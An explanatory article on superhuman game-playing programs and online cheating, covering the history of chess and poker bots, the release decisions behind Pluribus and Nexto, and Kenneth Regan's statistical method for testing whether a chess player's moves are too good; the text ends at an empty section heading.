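# Superhuman game bots and the integrity of online competitive play

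## How programs overtook human players and entered online games

In online competitive games, strangers play each other for ranking points, prizes or money. Chess, poker, shooters and strategy games are all popular online, and in several of them programs now play better than nearly everyone who competes. Anyone with a laptop can let such a program play on their account, or follow its advice during a game, and the opponent will see only a name and a series of moves. Platforms, tournament organisers, federations and poker sites therefore have to determine whether a person chose the moves. This takes statistics and computer security. It also takes a fair procedure, because a wrong decision can end a career.

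### When programs passed the best players

Programs overtook the best human players in chess first. IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue won a game against the world champion Garry Kasparov in February 1996 but lost the match 4–2. In May 1997 it won the rematch 3½–2½. Deep Blue was a purpose-built machine that filled two cabinets, and ordinary computers needed another decade to catch up. Programs on desktop machines won decisively in 2005 and again in 2006, when one beat the reigning champion Vladimir Kramnik. Nobody has staged a major match between a human and a computer since. In August 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, a program running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw.

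The strongest chess engines, programs that evaluate positions and find strong moves, are now free. One of them, Stockfish 18, is stronger than any human even on old or low-end hardware, according to its release notes. Stockfish 19, released in 2026, gained up to 44 points of playing strength in the project's own tests and added support for WebAssembly, a format that runs in web browsers.

Poker took longer because players cannot see each other's cards. Scientific American's *Humans Fold* recounts how a program called Libratus beat four professionals across 120,000 hands of two-player Texas Hold'em in 2017. It won partly by making oversized bets that, according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), top players did not use at the time. It needed 100 processors during play. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) cites a figure of over 15 million core-hours for Libratus's preparation (a core-hour is one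 processor core working for one hour). In 2019 a program called Pluribus, whose code its makers withheld, beat professionals at six-player tables using two processors and 128 gigabytes of memory.

Play at this level has since become a commercial product. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic et al., 2026) describes the program behind a training site for poker students. The program beat Slumbot, the champion program of 2018, by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands across 150,000 hands. The big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets, and a strong professional wins about five of them per 100 hands.

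General chatbots are a newer and less consistent source of advice. The best chatbot that Provost and colleagues tested lost 16 big blinds per 100 hands to the training site's program and misread the suits of about 2% of its own hands. Two months later, Li and colleagues gave chatbots a rulebook written by experienced players and a small program that selects the rules for the current situation. The best combination lost 5.7 big blinds per 100 hands, without any training on poker. Speed is still an obstacle at a live table. One chatbot in the earlier test took 636 hours to play 5,000 hands, or more than seven minutes a hand.

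The word "superhuman" is harder to apply to programs that play real-time video games. OpenAI (2019) announced that its system OpenAI Five had beaten OG, the world champions at the team battle game Dota 2, in two straight games, after practice equal to about 45,000 years of play. But the system could play only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI tried a pool of 25, progress was too slow to reach professional level in time for the match. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes a program that ranked above 99.8% of active players of the strategy game StarCraft II, which is elite play but not a victory over the best players. Nexto, a bot for the car-football game Rocket League, is poor at kickoffs, but a veteran player writes in PC Gamer's *Uh oh, people are now using AI to cheat in Rocket League* that it carries the ball more precisely than any human they had seen.

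*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) makes a firmer claim about a smaller game, a browser strategy game with several thousand active players. The bot trained for seven days on four graphics processors, then played from a laptop that had none. It spent two months on the public ladder and topped all ten weekly standings that overlapped that period. It won 189 of 256 games against the player whom the community regards as the best ever, but lost 48 of 158 against the top band of human opponents.

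These qualifications matter more to researchers than to organisers, because a bot that outranks 99.8% of players, or one that is weak only at kickoffs, still spoils almost every match it enters.

### Four uses and the traces they leave

An organiser who suspects that a player is using a program can look for evidence in the player's decisions, the timing of those decisions, the player's device and links between accounts. The device may show what else is running and how inputs reach the game. Links between accounts include shared hardware or payment details and identical habits of play. How much evidence each source yields depends on how the player uses the program.

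A bot plays the whole account, with no person choosing the moves. *Playing the Player* (2025) documents a poker bot called Patrick, developed on consumer hardware, which played 64,267 hands against 7,159 different people at one- and two-cent stakes. The volume of play can expose a bot, since programs do not tire. Timing can too, but some games hide it. The Generals.io bot took a median of 32 milliseconds to choose an action, but opponents could not see this because the game accepts one action every half second. Patrick is designed to exploit human opponents' mistakes rather than to play perfectly in theory, so comparing its decisions with perfect play could easily fail to detect it.

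For groups that run many bots for profit (bot farms), the evidence also includes links between accounts. These links need interpretation because human players can have several accounts too. Straka and colleagues ran their bot on two accounts to collect games faster, and the best human on the same ladder had three.

A club player who enters each of the opponent's moves into Stockfish and plays its reply is still at the board, but the engine makes all the choices. Within a few games, the decisions look wrong for a human because nearly every move is the engine's first choice. The timing may also look odd, since the player types and reads in the same way for every move, and an obvious recapture takes as long as the deepest move of the game. If the engine runs on the same machine as the game, there may be signs on the device, such as a second program or a game window that the player keeps leaving.

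Advice on a few moves is much harder to detect. Keren (2026), in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, simulated it with two copies of Stockfish set to play slightly above beginner level, and let a full-strength copy replace a single move by one side. One well-chosen replacement raised that side's average score from 0.515 to 0.705 per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. The gain for people may differ, since these were engines imitating weak players. A forty-move game with one such replacement contains only one suspicious decision, which could equally come from a player having a good day. The organiser has to add up such moves over many games, or hope for a change in the player's timing at the critical moment or a signal from the device.

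In shooters, software can help with aiming or reflexes alone while the person decides where to go and whom to fight. An aiming aid might pull the crosshair onto an opponent the instant one appears. The player's strategy still looks human, so evidence of the aid has to come from reaction times and accuracy, or from the device, where the aid must read the game's data or imitate mouse movements. Software can be much faster and more accurate than people. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) reports that FTW, a DeepMind program that played capture-the-flag in a shooter, reacted in 258 milliseconds, compared with 559 for humans, and hit with 80% accuracy, compared with 48%. FTW played the whole game rather than just assisting with aim, and it kept an advantage even after researchers lowered its accuracy to the human level.

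An account that plays at human speed can still be a bot. DeepMind capped AlphaStar at 22 actions every five seconds, and the professional player who helped set the limits said its control was excellent but did not feel superhuman.

### Ratings, engines and solvers

An Elo rating is a number for playing strength that rises with wins and falls with losses. Only the gap between two ratings has meaning. If players A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected score of A is

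$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A player's expected score is 0.5 against an opponent with an equal rating, 0.76 with a lead of 200 points and 0.91 with a lead of 400. Straka and colleagues recomputed ratings from all 173,776 ranked games of their test period. In the version where ratings changed most slowly, their bot led the next player by 154 points, which gives an expected score of 0.71. The bot scored 0.74 and 0.64 against the two strongest humans.

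By the same formula, the increase from 0.515 to 0.705 in Keren's result equals a gain of about 140 rating points from one move per game. Chessdom's *Chess News* reported a rating of 3,707 for Stockfish on a list of engine ratings. The formula also implies that a human rated 2,800 could expect to score roughly half a point in a hundred games against it, although the comparison is loose because engine and human ratings are based on separate pools of games.

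An engine gives its user an evaluation of each possible move. In one position, it might put White half a pawn ahead after the best move and three pawns behind after a natural-looking alternative. The difference, three and a half pawns, is the size of the mistake.

The counterpart in poker is a solver, a program that computes strategies an opponent can hardly exploit. These strategies often mix actions at random. Provost and colleagues illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors, where a player who picks each option at random a third of the time breaks even on average whatever the opponent does. A sharp opponent can exploit a player who favours rock. A poker solver might raise with a certain hand 70% of the time and call otherwise. Either action then agrees with the solver, so a single hand can rarely show whether the player was following one.

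### How far to trust a flag

Any test for cheating flags some honest players and misses some cheats. A false positive is an honest player whom the test flags. If a test flags 1% of honest players and a site has 9,800 of them, it produces 98 false positives. Power is the probability that the test flags a player who is cheating, so a test that catches 160 of 200 cheats has a power of 80%. The base rate is the share of all players who cheat. With 200 cheats among 10,000 players, it is 2%.

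These invented numbers already contain a trap. The test flags 258 people, and 98 of them, or 38%, are honest, even though it errs on only one honest player in a hundred. In general,

$$\text{share of flagged players who cheat} = \frac{\text{power} \times \text{base rate}}{\text{power} \times \text{base rate} + \text{false positive rate} \times (1 - \text{base rate})}$$

If the base rate falls to 0.2%, only 20 of the 10,000 players are cheats. The same test catches 16 of them and flags about 100 honest players, so roughly six in seven flagged players are innocent. To judge how far to trust a flag, an organiser needs to know both the test's error rates and how common cheating is in the group tested. The second number is usually the one the organiser knows least about.

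### Why online play is more exposed

In a playing hall, an arbiter can watch the players, search them for phones and notice who keeps leaving the board. Online, the organiser receives only the moves, their timing and whatever signals the player's own device sends. These don't cover a second device beside the keyboard. Keren considers cheating easier online and says Chess.com closes about 100,000 accounts a month for breaking fair-play rules.

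Opponents have even less information than the organiser about who is playing. DeepMind ran AlphaStar anonymously on the official StarCraft II server, where it reached the top league under the same match conditions as everyone else. According to PC Gamer, Rocket League players who thought they had met Nexto could only report the account and try to win anyway.

The organiser does gain a complete record in exchange. Straka and colleagues reconstructed 10,000 ranked games exactly, turn by turn, from the Generals.io archive. Few playing halls could supply a comparable record, which lets an organiser compare one player's decisions and timing with those of thousands of others.

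Protecting a competition starts before any game is played, when developers decide whether to publish a strong program. Organisers then test whether a player's decisions are too good, check for outside help on isolated moves, and search for bots by their timing and their links to other accounts. They also control what runs on players' devices and verify who is using them. When players report a suspicion, someone has to assess it. The last steps are ruling on individual cases and estimating how much cheating has gone undetected.

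## Deciding whether to publish a superhuman player

Someone who builds a superhuman player has to decide how much of it to publish. Other researchers want to check the result and build on it, and players want to practice against the program, but cheats want to use it in their games. The developer can publish more later but cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

The developer can publish the parts of a superhuman player separately. A paper can explain the method, and pseudocode can set it out step by step in a code-like form that computers can't run directly. Source code is the runnable version. Many strong programs also depend on weights, the numbers produced by training, of which there are often millions. Without them, the code plays like a beginner. The program also needs a tool that connects it to the game, to pass it each position and send back its actions.

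| What the developer offers | What a cheat still has to supply | What other researchers can do |
|---|---|---|
| Paper only | Code, training and a connection to the game | Check the reasoning and attempt their own version |
| Paper and pseudocode | The same, with less guesswork | Rebuild the main algorithms |
| Code without trained weights | Training and a connection to the game | Repeat the training, if they have the hardware |
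| Code and weights | A connection to the game | Test the exact player |
| Logged access | An account, and a way to pass on live positions unnoticed | Play against the program, but not inspect it |

With logged access, the program stays on the developer's server, and users send it positions or play matches against it. The developer can limit how quickly users make requests, close accounts and log every request. A poker site that suspected a customer of using the program could ask the developer whether hands from its tables appear in the log.

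Projects often publish only part of their work. RLBot, a framework for running custom bots in Rocket League, publishes most of its code but leaves out one central program to meet the game company's legal needs.

### How Pluribus became cheap

Noam Brown, a doctoral student who also worked at Facebook, and his supervisor, Tuomas Sandholm, built Pluribus in a collaboration between Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook. In 2019 it beat professionals at six-player poker. Developers of earlier poker programs had aimed for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In a two-player game, a program that plays its part of an equilibrium cannot lose on average. With six players, nobody knows an efficient way to find an equilibrium, and a player who follows one can still lose. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm therefore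 pursued the practical goal of building a program that consistently beats strong humans.

The program starts by playing at random against copies of itself. After each simulated hand it goes back over one player's decisions and calculates what the other available actions would have earned. For each action $a$ it keeps a running total called regret:

$$R_T(a) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl( v_t(a) - v_t \bigr)$$

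Here $v_t(a)$ is what the action would have earned in round $t$, and $v_t$ is what the player's strategy at the time earned on average. Actions with higher regret become more likely in the next round. Under one common rule, mentioned in Brown and Sandholm's (2017) paper on the earlier program Libratus, the program chooses actions in proportion to their positive regret. If raising has a regret of 300 chips, calling 100 and folding minus 50, it raises 75% of the time, calls 25% of the time and never folds.

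Pluribus learned very little from the first rounds, because every copy was still playing at random. So early in training, it gave round $t$ a weight of $t$. After 100 rounds, the first counted for 1/5,050 of the total weight instead of 1/100. The program also reduced computation by treating similar hands as identical and considering at most 14 bet sizes at any point.

This produces what Brown and Sandholm call the blueprint, a rough strategy for the whole game. Pluribus mostly follows it in the first of the four betting rounds. After that, it looks a short way ahead to work out a finer strategy for the hand in progress.

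Looking ahead is harder in poker than in chess. A chess engine can stop after some number of moves and put a value on the position it has reached. In poker that value depends on how the opponents will respond to the player's habits. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, all three moves look equally good one step ahead against an opponent who plays each move equally often, so a program might settle on rock every time. A real opponent would notice and switch to paper.

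Pluribus deals with this by letting every player choose among four ways of continuing when the look-ahead stops: the blueprint, or versions of it that lean towards folding, calling or raising. A lopsided strategy then scores badly in the program's calculation, because some opponent will pick the continuation that punishes it. Pluribus also works out what it would do with every hand it could hold before it acts, so its bets reveal little about its cards.

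Training took eight days (12,400 core-hours) on one 64-core server without graphics processors. This would have cost about $144 at the cloud prices of the time. Kahn (2019) reported in *A New A.I. Is Running the Table Against Poker Pros* that the makers could run the finished program on a laptop with enough memory.

Libratus, which played a game with only two players, took some 1,200 times as many core-hours to prepare as Pluribus and used 1,400 cores during play, compared with 28 for Pluribus, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019). At the price per core-hour behind the $144 figure, preparing Libratus would have cost about $174,000. Libratus's searches always ran to the end of the hand, and the number of possibilities grows exponentially with extra players. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Supplementary Materials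 for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, estimate that Pluribus's shorter look-ahead cut the computing and memory needs by a factor of probably at least 100,000. Their changes to the self-play stage helped much less, with perhaps a sixfold speedup.

Over 10,000 hands against changing groups of five professionals, Pluribus won 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands. The standard error was 2.5, so its true advantage could have been close to zero or close to ten. The professionals knew which opponent was the program but found no weakness they could exploit. In a separate test, Facebook AI (2019) reported that Linus Loeliger, whom many consider the best player of this format, lost 0.5 big blinds per 100 hands to five copies of Pluribus. The standard error was 1.0, so the result doesn't show which was the better player. But few of a poker site's customers play as well as Loeliger, and a program that can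 compete with him would do far better against them.

### Why its makers kept the code private

Brown and Sandholm wrote that, because people play poker for money, "the risk associated with releasing the code outweighs the benefits." They published pseudocode for the main components instead, so that other researchers could broadly reproduce the work. Scientific American reported that the team expected releasing the code to help superhuman programs spread, which could severely disrupt online poker. In an interview quoted by Smithsonian Magazine, Brown said of such programs' possible effect on the game, "It could be very dangerous for the poker community."

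Pluribus needed little computing power, which made it scientifically interesting but also made its code more dangerous to release. A cheat would have needed a supercomputer to run Libratus but only a good laptop to run Pluribus. Brown told Business Insider that similar software could probably run on an iPhone with only a mild loss of strength.

The team also decided against putting Pluribus online to challenge all comers, according to Pressman (2019) in *Why Facebook’s Card Shark Poker Bot Won’t Ruin the Game*. Brown explained that the project was about advancing AI, "not about making a poker bot."

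Brown and Sandholm also had a commercial reason to keep the code private. They disclosed in their paper that they part-own two companies, Strategic Machine and Strategy Robot, which hold exclusive licences to earlier code from Sandholm's laboratory. That code makes up the bulk of Pluribus. Strategic Machine applies the technology to poker, among other fields. Brown told Business Insider that the effect on the poker community was part of the reason for withholding the code, but an outsider cannot tell how large a part. The warning about online poker may still be entirely right, but the makers' financial interest in withholding the code makes the decision weaker evidence of how seriously they took the danger.

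### How Nexto reached ranked matches

The developers of Nexto, the Rocket League bot, released the whole player for anyone to download. Nexto came out of RLGym, a community project that provides software for training Rocket League bots by trial and error. According to *AI Cheat Bedevils Popular Esport*, it learned from about 250,000 hours, or roughly 29 years, of play against itself. *Necto*, by Rolv-Arild, one of the bot's developers, places it in the top 0.12% of players in one-against-one matches, the top 0.95% in pairs and the top 0.46% in teams of three, so it was not superhuman overall. The developers meant it for offline practice and for tournaments between bots.

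RLGym and RLBot both block online play, but the block is in the software that connects a bot to the game, and the trained player works with any connection that supplies the same information. When Nexto was a couple of months old, someone wrote separate tools for using a bot online and "just took Nexto from the public repository," as one of RLGym's creators put it in a Reddit discussion quoted by Kotaku. Players warned each other that the tools were very easy to install. Complaints about bots in ranked matches spread in January 2023, and on 19 January the game's developer, Psyonix, announced that it had banned "a number" of accounts.

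RLGym's creators had known that people could use their project to cheat, though they never intended that, PC Gamer reported. One of them, who goes by Aech, thought that many similar bots were unlikely to follow because Nexto had been so hard to make. Building it took expertise in distributed computing and machine learning, and a sense of what makes good players good. It was "not easily replicable," Aech wrote in remarks quoted in Gizmodo's *Machine Learning AI Has Beat Chess*. Still, Aech expected somebody to eventually train a better bot with the same software.

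All this was probably true of building a rival to Nexto, but it offered no protection against Nexto itself. The person who took it online needed none of that expertise, because the developers had already built and published the bot. All that remained was to connect it to the game.

Psyonix told the developers not to release any more bots this strong until it had the situation under control. The developers planned to keep their next bot, Tecko, within a core group, but Rolv-Arild's project page lists it as cancelled for lack of improvement. Nexto+, a stronger version of the existing bot, stayed private, though it might appear in bot tournaments.

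Keeping later work private did not affect the copies already in circulation. The original project has ended, but in October 2025 VirxEC published a version of Nexto adapted to a newer edition of the RLBot framework (*RLBot v5 Necto family*, 2025). At about that time, the professional player Vatira complained publicly about bots in Rocket League, and a product manager for the game replied that the problem was "top of mind" and that new countermeasures were on the way, Insider Gaming reported. These bots may not have been Nexto or derived from it. Aech had predicted from the start that other bots would appear, and the training software was also public.

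A later bot, Ripple, shows a different problem with practice partners. Human players complained that Nexto reacted too fast and played unnaturally. Ripple's developer therefore trained it first on about 37,000 hours of play by professionals and other top-ranked humans, according to Weights & Biases' *Ripple*, then let it improve by self-play with a penalty for departing from human-like actions. It also has a built-in delay of about 200 milliseconds, a typical human reaction time. These changes make Ripple a fairer and more useful opponent, but they would also remove some of the clearest signs of a bot if anyone used it in ranked matches. A developer who makes a bot more human therefore has more reason to be careful about releasing it.

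People can play against Ripple through Rocket Host, a plugin that starts a separate game server for a player and friends, according to BakkesPlugins. This keeps the bot away from ranked opponents as long as nobody can copy it and connect it elsewhere.

### Chess, where there is nothing left to withhold

Keeping a new chess engine private would now do almost nothing to prevent cheating. Stockfish is open source, and its free download includes everything a user needs to run it at full strength. A stronger engine would give a cheat little additional help.

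Open chess engines also make cheating easier to investigate. An investigator, the accused player and an appeal panel can all run the same version of Stockfish on the same game and compare the results. Researchers can also use Stockfish to study cheating without involving any cheaters, as Keren did. If the best engine were secret, only its owner could check a claim that a player had copied its moves.

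Poker was different in 2019 because no one had published a program that could beat professionals at six-player tables, so withholding the code could at least in principle help limit cheating online.

### What withholding delayed

The benefit of withholding a bot is roughly the extra harm its release would cause each month, multiplied by the number of months before cheats would get something equally useful anyway. Nobody knows either number for Pluribus, but there is some evidence about the second.

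Makers of private poker bots could start from a known method. According to Brown and Sandholm, every competitive Texas Hold'em program for at least the previous six years had computed its strategy with some version of regret minimisation. Their earlier paper on Libratus explained how to combine it with search during play, and the pseudocode for Pluribus supplied much of the remaining detail. The computing power cost only $144, so it was not an obstacle either.

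Bot operators did not need a program that could beat professionals, because bots make their money from ordinary players. Pluribus is not designed to exploit those players, since it plays the same strategy whatever its opponents' habits. Patrick, a low-stakes poker bot, did exploit human mistakes. Commercial groups such as Bot Farm Corporation ran their own bots without the Pluribus code.

The case for withholding code depends on how much harder it is to build a program from a description than to run a finished one. Brown and Sandholm drew on 16 years of work in Sandholm's laboratory, and a competent programmer with their pseudocode would still have had to write, debug and test a large system. Many people who would run a finished program could not do that. The best evidence is Nexto. Anyone could have used RLGym to train a strong bot, yet the cheating that alarmed players began when one person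 connected a ready-made one. Publishing the Pluribus code might have let anyone with a suitable laptop run a superhuman poker bot, rather than only a few specialist groups.

Any delay would have been temporary. By 2026 a training site had built a business around a top two-player program, and Li and colleagues' rulebook had brought general chatbots much closer to that level. Neither is a free six-player bot, so these developments don't show when any protection from the decision ended. But they suggest that a developer facing the same choice today would gain less time by keeping the code private. The decision probably kept casual cheats away from a superhuman bot for some years but did little to hinder professional bot makers.

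### What it cost researchers and defenders

Pseudocode is much less useful than a program for checking a result. If another team builds its own Pluribus and the copy plays worse, the team cannot easily tell whether the original claim was too strong or its own version has a bug. Retraining is cheap, but testing against elite humans is expensive. The professionals in the main experiment shared $50,000, about 350 times the cost of the computing.

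Luck adds to the problem. Brown and Sandholm used a statistical method called AIVAT, which removes much of the luck from each hand's result and cuts the variance by a factor of about nine. Without it, they would have needed about 90,000 hands to match the precision they got from 10,000. But AIVAT uses the probabilities that the program assigned to each possible action with each possible hand, and an outsider who has only a record of the hands played cannot calculate them.

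Access to rival programs also helps researchers measure progress. In the Libratus paper, Brown and Sandholm pointed out that nobody had shown that DeepStack, a competing program, was better than earlier top programs that were publicly available. They tested Libratus against their own previous champion, and Libratus won by 6.3 big blinds per 100 hands. Later researchers could not test their own six-player programs against Pluribus in this way.

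Defenders have a similar complaint. With a copy of the program, a poker site could generate as many hands of known bot play as it liked and test its detection methods on them. It could also compare a suspect's decisions with the program's own probabilities. A description helps much less, though it can reveal some habits. Brown and Sandholm reported that Pluribus often opens a betting round with a bet after only calling in the previous round, which professionals usually avoid. The professionals who played it also remarked on its unusual bet sizes. But a cheat could give up such habits without losing much, and a detector trained to recognise Pluribus might miss a bot built differently.

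Nexto's full public release helped defenders to some extent, because anyone could practise against the bot offline and look for weaknesses. The RLGym author in Kotaku's report called this the one silver lining. Nexto also does not change after training, so any weakness players find will remain. But Psyonix still had to build countermeasures even though it had the same files as the cheats, and most players who met the bot in ranked matches had never trained against it.

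A developer could publish only a paper and give the program, under contract, to the security staff of poker sites or game companies. The staff could use it to build and test detectors, but someone might leak the copy. Independent researchers would still not have access, and the developer would have to choose which companies to trust.

Logged access would serve more people, but it would not rule out copying. Ripple's developer had recordings of human matches that did not include the players' inputs, so he trained a separate model to infer the inputs and then taught the bot to imitate them. A determined group could try a similar method on recorded games against a hosted program. Poker would make this harder, because a folded hand is never shown and a strategy that mixes its actions takes many examples to copy. Limiting the number of hands per account would further slow such a group, which is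 one reason to keep the log.

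## Testing whether a chess player's moves are too good

Anyone can check a suspect's moves against Stockfish's, but the number of matches means little on its own, because good players often find the engine's move and some positions leave few other reasonable moves. An investigator needs to know how often an honest player of the same strength would have matched the engine in the same positions.

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo and an international master, started building software to test whether a player's moves are too good after a dispute over Vladimir Kramnik's play in 2006. By 2022, Time reported, he had used it on more than a million games in under three years, and the International Chess Federation (FIDE) was paying him to monitor tournaments. FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024) name his method as the only statistical one the federation has approved.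 The first stage quickly screens every player in a tournament, and the second is a full test that takes hours per game.

### Screening a tournament

The screening program counts how often a player's moves match the engine's first choice and measures the centipawn loss on the rest. It then converts the result to Regan's scale, on which every player has an expected score of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, whatever their rating. These are the mean and standard deviation of the number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin.

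The raw match rates behind the scale vary less with strength than one might expect. According to Regan in *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained*, a player rated 1400 matches Stockfish on about 39% of moves and one rated 2800 on about 61%. A player rated near 2100 matches on about half.

A fixed procedure avoids two mistakes that accusers make at home. An engine's top choice changes as it calculates, so an accuser watching it may count a match if the player's move was at the top at any moment. Accusers also tend to pick the stretch of a game that looks most suspicious. The screening program limits the engine to a set amount of calculation and by default checks every move from 9 through 60.

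Regan regards scores below 60 as normal. By chance, a score of 65 or more occurs about once in 750 performances, and 70 or more about once in 30,000. But FIDE's prize-giving events produce nearly 100,000 performances a year, so about three honest players should reach 70 each year. In 2023 the screening gave a 75 to a player rated in the 1400s who had won only four points from nine games, fewer than would be expected from someone using an engine.

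Regan therefore uses a high screening score only as a reason to look further, never as a verdict. In *Predictive Modeling and Fraud Detection in Chess* (2017), he estimated that screening takes 5 to 10 minutes per game on one processor core, compared with 4 to 8 hours for the full test.

### Predicting every move

The full test starts from the engine's evaluation of each legal move and estimates how likely a player of a given strength is to choose it. Regan (2024), in *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess*, gives the central equation as

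$$p_i = p_1^{\,\exp\left((\delta_i/s)^c\right)}$$

Here $p_1$ is the probability that the player chooses the engine's best move, and $p_i$ is the probability of some other move $i$. The loss $\delta_i$ is how much worse that move is than the best one, in pawns. The other two numbers describe the player. A player with a low $s$, which Regan calls sensitivity, notices small differences between moves. A player with a high $c$, or consistency, rarely makes large mistakes. Since $p_1$ is less than one, raising it to a higher power makes it smaller, so the formula gives worse moves lower probabilities.

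Take an invented player with $s = 0.05$ and $c = 0.5$, in a position with three legal moves that lose 0, 0.1 and 0.5 pawns. For the second move, $0.1/0.05 = 2$, the square root of 2 is 1.41, and $\exp(1.41)$ is about 4.11. The same steps give 23.6 for the third. The three probabilities must add up to one:

$$p_1 + p_1^{4.11} + p_1^{23.6} = 1$$

The solution is $p_1 \approx 0.73$. The second move has a probability of about 0.27 and the third about 0.0006. A weaker player with $s = 0.10$ would find the best move only a little less often, 66% of the time, but would make the half-pawn mistake about once in 50 tries instead of once in 1,800.

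The same player's chance of matching the engine changes a great deal from one position to another:

| Position | Losses of the three moves, in pawns | Probability of each move |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly equal moves | 0, 0.01, 0.02 | 0.46, 0.30, 0.24 |
| One move somewhat better | 0, 0.1, 0.5 | 0.73, 0.27, under 0.001 |
| One good move | 0, 2, 3 | 0.99, 0.01, almost 0 |

The equation uses only the engine's values and the player's two numbers, with no information about pieces or squares (Regan's working version adds a third number for the player). Regan fitted it to the games of two former world champions who tied for first at Montreal in 1979, and the results matched their reputations. Anatoly Karpov, known for exploiting tiny advantages, had a lower $s$ than Mikhail Tal (0.016 against 0.026). Tal, known for surviving wild complications, had a higher $c$ than Karpov (0.36 against 0.31).

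In a cheating test, however, Regan sets $s$ and $c$ from the suspect's rating, using values trained on other people's games. He does not fit them to the suspect's own games because a few games are too small a sample, and any engine help in them would distort the fit. *Cheating Detection and Player Estimation* (Regan, 2024) describes the training set as in-person games at slow time controls from 2010 to 2019, mostly between players whose ratings were within 10 points of the same marker.

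### From probabilities to a z-score

Before computing any totals, Regan removes moves that reveal little about the player's own judgement. In the 2017 procedure, these were the first eight turns, later opening moves that players rated 2300 or above had already played, repeated positions, and turns where one side was more than three pawns ahead. He also allowed the suspect a margin by using the $s$ and $c$ of a player rated about 25 points higher.

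Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, write out the z-score for the remaining moves. In the notation used here,

$$z = \frac{\sum_t m_t - \sum_t p_{1,t}}{\sqrt{\sum_t p_{1,t}\,(1 - p_{1,t})}}$$

where $m_t$ is 1 if the player matched the engine on turn $t$ and 0 if not, and $p_{1,t}$ is the predicted chance of a match on that turn. The top line is the number of matches beyond expectation, and the bottom line is the standard deviation. With 200 positions and a 50% chance of a match in each, the expected number is 100 and the standard deviation 7.1. A player with 135 matches would have a z-score of 4.9.

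That calculation treats moves as independent, which is not quite right, since a player who has found a good plan may match the engine several times in a row. To allow for this, Regan (2022), in *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*, lowers the z-score by 10 to 15%, which would reduce the 4.9 to about 4.2 to 4.4.

He checks the corrected scores on artificial players made from the games of many real ones. In 2017 he reported 10,000 trials of nine games at each rating level from 1600 to 2700. If the method is safe, the artificial players' z-scores should follow the bell curve, with about one in 740 above 3.

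Match counting is one of three tests. Another counts any of the top moves as a match when several have equal value, which happens in 8 to 10% of positions. The third compares the player's scaled centipawn loss with the loss the model predicts. FIDE's rules combine the three into a single z-score.

### Why forced moves mislead

Suppose a fifth of positions have an obvious best move, a proportion Regan uses for illustration. A player rated 2100, who matches the engine's choice on half of all moves, must then match it on about 37.5% of the harder ones. If that player enters a tournament of sharp exchanges in which half the positions are obvious, the expected number of matches per hundred moves rises from 50 to about 69, with no improvement in play.

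An accuser who finds that 69% of a player's moves match the engine's, and compares that with the usual 50%, will see something close to a one-in-10,000 event. Screening makes the same error because it uses broad averages. The full test predicts 69 matches, so it returns a z-score of zero. A position with only one legal move doesn't change the full test's z-score, because it adds one to both the expected and actual counts and nothing to the standard deviation.

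Regan says the most common result of a full test is this kind of correction, and a player who screened above 65 often falls back into the normal range. Hans Niemann's 2022 win over Magnus Carlsen is a well-known example. According to The Spectrum's *From ‘toilet-gate’ to anal beads*, Niemann matched the engine on 71% of moves, about ten points above the norm for a player of Carlsen's class, but the model had projected 69%.

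### Thresholds and the number of players tested

FIDE treats a z-score above 5.00 in person, or above 4.25 online, as grounds for presuming that a player cheated, even without other evidence. If the federation opens a case, the player has to rebut the presumption. A score of 2.50 or more can support a case that also has independent evidence.

| z-score | Chance for an honest player | Expected among 100,000 honest performances | Role in FIDE's rules |
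|---|---|---|---|
| 2.50 | 1 in 161 | 621 | Can support other evidence |
| 4.00 | 1 in 31,574 | 3 | Can support other evidence |
| 4.25 | 1 in about 94,000 | 1 | Sufficient alone online |
| 5.00 | 1 in about 3.5 million | 0.03 | Sufficient alone in person |

The third column shows why a threshold may be less strict than it sounds. In a single open tournament with 500 honest players, the chance that at least one reaches a z-score of 4 is about 1 in 60. Anyone who searches a year of tournaments for the most suspicious performance will find an honest player with a z-score near 4. Regan calls this problem the look-elsewhere effect, a term from physics.

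Testing the same person repeatedly has a similar effect, as Turk and Polson point out. A professional who plays 25 events a year without cheating has roughly a one-in-seven chance of reaching a z-score of 2.5 at least once. Choosing which games to test after seeing them carries the same risk of a false positive. Nine rounds contain 21 different runs of four or more consecutive games, so an investigator who reports only the most suspicious run should multiply the chance of a false positive by up to 21. With the full factor of 21, a z-score of 4 corresponds to a chance of about 1 in 1,500.

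Specialists can overlook this effect too. Regan considers an open with 500 players, three of whom score 3.54. Combining the scores gives $3 \times 3.54/\sqrt{3} = 6.13$, or odds of more than a billion to one, and he concludes that somebody almost certainly cheated, even if nobody can tell who. But those odds apply only if the investigator named the three players in advance. Among 500 honest players, the chance that at least three reach 3.54 is about 1 in 6,500. With 200 tournaments of that size a year, this would happen about once in 30 years. The three scores are still good evidence of cheating, but much weaker evidence than the combined figure suggests.

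Other evidence of cheating lowers the threshold because players with such evidence against them are more likely to be cheats. Suppose 30% of players caught with a phone are cheating. Of 1,000 such players, 700 are honest, and only about four of those would reach 2.5. Even if only half of the 300 cheats reach it, 97% of the players with both a phone and a high score are cheats.

However, the evidence has to be relevant to cheating. Regan's counterexample is a player in green sneakers. These may be rarer in a tournament hall than phones, but they don't suggest cheating, and an arbiter who counts any oddity as evidence will find one on almost everybody.

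### What a z-score of 4 means in person and online

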